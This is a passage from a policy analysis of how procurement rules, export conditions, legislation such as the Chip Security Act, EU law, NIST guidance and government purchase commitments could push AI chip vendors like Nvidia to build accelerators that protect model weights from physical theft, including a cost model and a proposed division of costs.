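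The secretary must then put these standards into the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The standards will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a Pentagon contract, but not vendors that only sell chips to those companies. They could still affect Nvidia indirectly, if a cloud company that had to meet a physical security standard asked for a more secure chip. But the cloud company could hire more guards instead, which is quicker and may satisfy the same standard.

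Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, though the Pentagon had to send Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. It also requires the defense secretary to weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it might slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They also cite a June presidential memorandum that ordered a review of purchasing rules so that agencies could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

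Other measures concern guidance and reporting. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 of the same law gives related security work to the NSA's AI Security Center. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Another Senate proposal on Pentagon contractors, S.4656, counts the theft of model weights as an incident (GovInfo). Better reporting would help buyers judge how often thefts happen, which they can hardly do now, but it would not require anyone to buy a more secure chip.

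Government purchases are also small compared with the commercial market. IFP puts federal AI contracts at $4.6 billion in August 2023, after a rise of almost 1,200 percent in a year. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in that much in about four days. The federal total is probably much higher now, but it also includes software and services. Even if it were ten times as large and all spent on Nvidia's accelerators, it would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales, barely more than the 9 percent at which a requirement would start to pay for itself. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to change Nvidia's main product by threatening to buy elsewhere, but it could be a very important customer for a separate secure version.

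### Conditions on exports

Export rules can cover many more sales because they apply to private buyers too. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directed the Commerce Department to invite companies to propose complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, for other countries. As Jang quotes the order, each package must include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems". Selected packages can receive federal loans and guarantees, so the programme is partly a subsidy.

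The order doesn't specify which measures are enough. Commerce asked for comments between October and December 2025 in a notice with nearly thirty questions. In early 2026, elsiejang1 wrote that the programme still lacked specific guidance on hardware.

The effect of any condition on hardware would depend heavily on its wording. If Commerce asked only for a TEE on the accelerator, Nvidia's existing GPUs would pass and most rival chips would fail. Nvidia would gain an advantage without building anything new, and the weights would still sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. To get more physical protection, Commerce would have to specify the attacker, such as an operator who owns the server and can probe its memory connections, and ask for evidence that the chip resists such an attack. Overseas data centres are a sensible place to start, because their operators may have to obey a foreign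 government.

The Chip Security Act shows how Congress might require a specific feature in a chip. The bill, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling by making advanced AI chips traceable after they leave the United States. It does not protect model weights. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August gave Commerce a year to require location verification, using technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed an American company to certify that it still controlled its chips. It also allowed a ping test, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

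The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account calls for some caution.

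The bill moved forward after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China:

- In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).
- In July it was in a planned amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).
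- On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed attaching it and related bills, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress had still to pass the whole package.

On 30 November, without waiting for the vote, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool, to help detect smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new compliance chief will report to the board and to Jensen Huang, who has returned as chief executive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). On 3 December, senators questioned Huang about smuggling at a televised hearing.

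So a credible threat of legislation can get a vendor to act before any law exists, and an industry group's claim that something is infeasible is a poor guide to what its members can do. But location tracking was an easy feature to demand, because vendors can add much of it through software, on chips they have already designed, with little risk of delay. A law limited to technology that is feasible on the day it passes could not require tamper sensors or encrypted high-bandwidth memory, which no accelerator vendor has ready. To require those, Congress would have to set a deadline several years ahead, as the NSA did for quantum-resistant algorithms.

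### Europe's product law and America's guidance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks to their products, protect the confidentiality of the data they process, and fix vulnerabilities for a stated support period. The law requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to meet the main requirements from December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, 2.5 percent of turnover would exceed $10 billion.

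A fine of that size would easily justify the investment in the example, but the Act probably doesn't require protection from a state with physical access. The risk assessment depends on a product's intended purpose and conditions of use, so a vendor can say that its accelerators belong in guarded data centres and treat memory probes as a small risk. The Act also places "tamper-resistant microprocessors" in a class that needs an outside assessment, while makers of processors with ordinary security functions can sometimes assess themselves. An outside assessment would give buyers a more trustworthy result, but a vendor could avoid it by not claiming tamper resistance. Chips that a cloud company builds for its own data centres and never sells may fall outside the Act.

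In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the technical guidance that purchasing rules later cite. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft also known as IR 8320E, explains how to protect an AI model with confidential computing. The draft, which closed for comment on 13 July 2026, is not binding and presents its design as only one possible solution.

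The draft's example is also narrower than its subject, because it runs entirely on a CPU and large models run on accelerators. It encrypts a model, starts a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud with Intel's TDX, and releases the decryption key after Intel's attestation service approves the machine. The model then makes predictions from sample health data. Bartock and colleagues also qualify several assurances with "under normal operation" or a condition that the platform is patched, which leaves open what happens when someone attaches a probe. Jang had asked for this series of NIST reports to be updated to cover accelerators, and noted that no international standard covered them either. China's general framework for confidential computing, in force since August 2025, also omits them.

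NIST could help at low cost by defining levels of resistance to physical attack for accelerators. Purchasing officers and export officials could then cite a level instead of inventing a test.

Congress also has three larger proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models. These main powers address what a model does rather than the theft of its weights. A regulator that can block a release could perhaps require secure hardware first, but this would affect chip vendors only indirectly, and long after they had finished the design.

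### What public money has bought so far

IFP proposes a two- to three-year programme, led from the White House, to make SL5 available if the country needs it. Several parts of the programme could affect chip vendors.

One option is for the US government to share its anti-tamper technology. It has developed ways to stop an enemy from taking apart captured equipment, and has kept some of them from industry because they are sensitive. IFP wants agencies to license or release what they can, and to pay small companies to adapt it. This could save a vendor some engineering time, though how much is hard to judge from outside. AMD's Versal chips suggest that the large vendors already know a good deal about tamper detection. The harder problem is fitting anti-tamper protection around an accelerator that uses more than a kilowatt.

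IFP also wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund secure components until they reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5. The scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. At level 5, engineers have tested a component in a realistic setting, but nobody has put it into a finished product. The vendor would still have to fit it into a chip, verify the whole design and risk a delay, which was the largest cost in the example.

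Test sites may be the most cost-effective of IFP's ideas. A federal agency would maintain sites where specialists attack AI hardware with probes and side-channel equipment. Publishing the results would let every buyer see how well each chip resists attack, so vendors could charge for better security.

The proposal also includes a small, highly secure data centre, which the Pentagon or the Department of Energy would fund. It would run finished models but not train large new ones. Government agencies could use it for sensitive work, and it could hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. It would also give vendors a first customer for secure accelerators. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

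The government has already funded work on a related problem. In September 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave (unrelated to Apple's component of the same name), a CHIPS Act programme that pays Intel to make advanced chips in the United States for defence and intelligence. In August 2025 the government bought a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, partly with CHIPS Act money it had not yet paid out, including $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Intel said it would still carry out the programme.

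The money helps against attackers in the supply chain, because a trusted factory makes it harder to add a backdoor during manufacture. But a chip from that factory can still have an exposed memory bus. The award does show that Congress will pay for hardware security on this scale, which is nearly four times the $0.8 billion assumed earlier for engineering a separate secure accelerator.

Britain funded an attempt to change the processor itself. Its Digital Security by Design programme began in 2019 with about £70 million of public money and a plan for industry to add £117 million. It backed CHERI, a technology that researchers at Cambridge and the American institute SRI International had been developing since 2010 with DARPA's support. A CHERI processor attaches limits to each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, so a faulty program can't reach beyond the memory it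 should use. Arm built a prototype processor called Morello, and the first boards shipped in January 2022.

Morello worked well enough for companies and universities to test real software on it. But Arm treated it as a research project and had not announced a mainstream processor with CHERI when the programme ended in 2025. Smaller firms such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor have developed CHERI products, mostly for embedded devices. Public money therefore got CHERI into working chips and then into niche products. Software makers had to adapt their programs, and no very large customer promised to buy the chips. Apple, by contrast, paid for its own memory tagging, which is less thorough than CHERI, and put it in every new iPhone.

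Accelerators might do better than Morello because memory encryption requires few changes to a customer's software, but they would have the same trouble if nobody promised to buy them.

### A promise to buy

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if the product passes an agreed test. The vendor pays for development, and the government pays nothing if the product fails. With a research grant, the government spends the money whether or not the research produces anything.

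In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers received an extra payment on early doses and in return agreed to a low price for later ones.

For a secure accelerator, let F be the engineering cost, p the premium per chip, and c the added cost of making it. If the vendor could have sold the same number of ordinary chips, the premium is all it gains, and the smallest order that covers its costs is

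N = F / (p − c)

Suppose again that engineering costs $0.8 billion, the tougher package adds $500 per chip, and the ordinary chip sells for $54,000, roughly the price in the earlier example.

| Premium | Extra paid per chip | Chips needed | Total order | Part that is premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,400 | 163,000 | $9.7 billion | $0.88 billion |
| 20% | $10,800 | 78,000 | $5.0 billion | $0.84 billion |
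| 50% | $27,000 | 30,000 | $2.4 billion | $0.82 billion |

The size of the total order varies a lot, but the premium always comes to a little over $0.8 billion because it has to cover the same engineering cost. The government could also let AI labs buy the chips and cover only the 20 percent premium itself, or $0.84 billion on 78,000 chips. If the labs paid the first 5 percentage points of the premium, the public share would be about $0.63 billion.

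A vendor will want a larger order if it might fail the test. With an 80 percent chance of passing, it needs an order of about 97,000 chips at the 20 percent premium, instead of 78,000. It will also want some allowance for delay. Even so, 97,000 is little more than 1 percent of the eight million chips a year in the Nvidia example.

Vendors would have to believe the government's promise to pay. A vendor starting now would deliver in about 2030, after at least one presidential election, so Congress would need to set the money aside at the beginning. To test the chips, the government could give an independent team a number of them, a budget and several months, and pay the vendor only if the team failed to extract the weights. RAND's SL4 budget of $10 million per operation could be a starting point for the team's budget. Such a test would be better than requiring chips to be "tamperproof", which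 is too vague, or to include a list of parts, which would reward a vendor for fitting sensors that don't work.

At Nvidia's current pace, a secure version of a 2029 chip would look slow by 2032, so one successful chip would not be enough for long. Later secure versions should need less new engineering, but vendors may not build them if the commitment covers only one generation.

### Objections to public action

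Security rules often reward paperwork. The Pentagon's contractor scheme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is a bad sign for Section 1513, which requires the secretary to build on existing schemes like it where feasible. In August 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase, due on 10 November, and left self-assessments in place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon did so partly because companies were struggling to meet standards that already applied. The law firm Freshfields says some contractors had accepted defence security terms without spending the time and money to understand them, though firms that invested early gained a competitive advantage.

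Vendors can already match their ordinary products to existing federal rules. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) mentions nation-state adversaries and lists the frameworks that its technology supports, including those for cloud services, health records and criminal-justice data. It describes protections against hypervisors, administrators and other customers, but makes no claim about physical probing. An agency could buy these products and satisfy its auditors, yet be no safer from a physical attack. The remedy is to test chips by attacking them, as the payment card networks do. This costs more than checking documents and requires experts whom governments find hard to hire.

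A special government chip might also be **made in small volumes and soon out of date**. The Pentagon has had this problem with manufacturing. From 2004 it relied on IBM as a trusted source of advanced chips. IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes. A secure accelerator two generations behind would be of little use to a lab racing its rivals. The vendor can reduce the gap by using the same silicon in the government and commercial versions and changing only the package, provided the shared silicon already contains the memory encryption.

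Protection may make AI slower, and some officials would regard that as a security risk because a foreign competitor could get ahead. This objection is strong for training, which existing protection already slows noticeably, but weaker for running finished models, where good software loses only a few percent of speed. IFP proposes developing the tools now and deciding later where to use them. That is reasonable for research and test sites but works less well for chips, since a lab can't add a missing circuit to a finished chip in an emergency.

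Foreign customers may suspect, with some reason, that a chip hardened with the American government's help contains a back door. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia publicly denied that there were any. Location tracking will not calm these fears, even if it has no access to customers' data. Protected accelerators are also designed so that their owners can't inspect their contents.

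Vendors could publish the design of the security parts, as Caliptra's sponsors did, and let laboratories in several countries test them. They should also keep weight protection separate from location tracking, so that a customer can accept the protection without wondering whether it also tracks the chip. Foreign buyers can't check an anti-tamper method that relies partly on being secret within the government, so published methods are more suitable for chips that vendors mean to export, even if the secret ones are somewhat stronger.

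Finally, taxpayers might pay for something that vendors would have built anyway. The pneumococcal commitment attracted this criticism because the main vaccines were already well advanced in 2009. Nvidia could afford the engineering in the example without a grant, since it would cost no more than the company spends in a few days. A grant would be absurd for ordinary confidential computing, because Google assembled the TPU 8tx and Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal to meet commercial demand. A grant is easier to justify for tamper protection around the accelerator's memory, since no vendor has announced it and the labs that want it have not promised to pay.

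### Dividing the cost

These objections are reasons to split the cost, with private buyers continuing to pay for the protections they already want and public funds paying only for resistance to physical attack.

| Part of the protection | Who already wants it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, attestation and encrypted links | Banks, hospitals, consumer platforms and labs | Buyers, through the price |
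| Root of trust with a published design | Cloud companies | Buyers together, as with Caliptra |
| Encrypted accelerator memory | Labs, and owners of models on customers' premises | Vendor and government jointly |
| Tamper-sensing package | A few labs, and defence and intelligence agencies | Government commitment, with a contribution from labs |
| Independent attack tests | Any serious buyer, though each would rather use someone else's | Government at first, then fees from vendors |

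Memory encryption is the difficult case because it has to go into the common chip, where a delay would affect all of Nvidia's sales, and no government will insure a vendor against a $27 billion loss. The vendor could include a switch to turn the feature off if it isn't ready, and the government could pay a bonus for each chip on which it works. The vendor would still bear the schedule risk but would have a reason to try. An export condition with a date around 2030 would add pressure and would apply to AMD and Google as well as Nvidia.

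Public money could also give a vendor a reason to reserve physical protection for the chips it sells to the government, much as AMD at first reserved memory encryption for its PRO processors. A purchase commitment should therefore set a condition on later sales. The vaccine makers accepted a low long-term price in exchange for the early bonus. A chip vendor could likewise agree that, once the government has covered the engineering cost, any customer can turn on memory encryption for free and buy the tougher package for little more than it costs to make.
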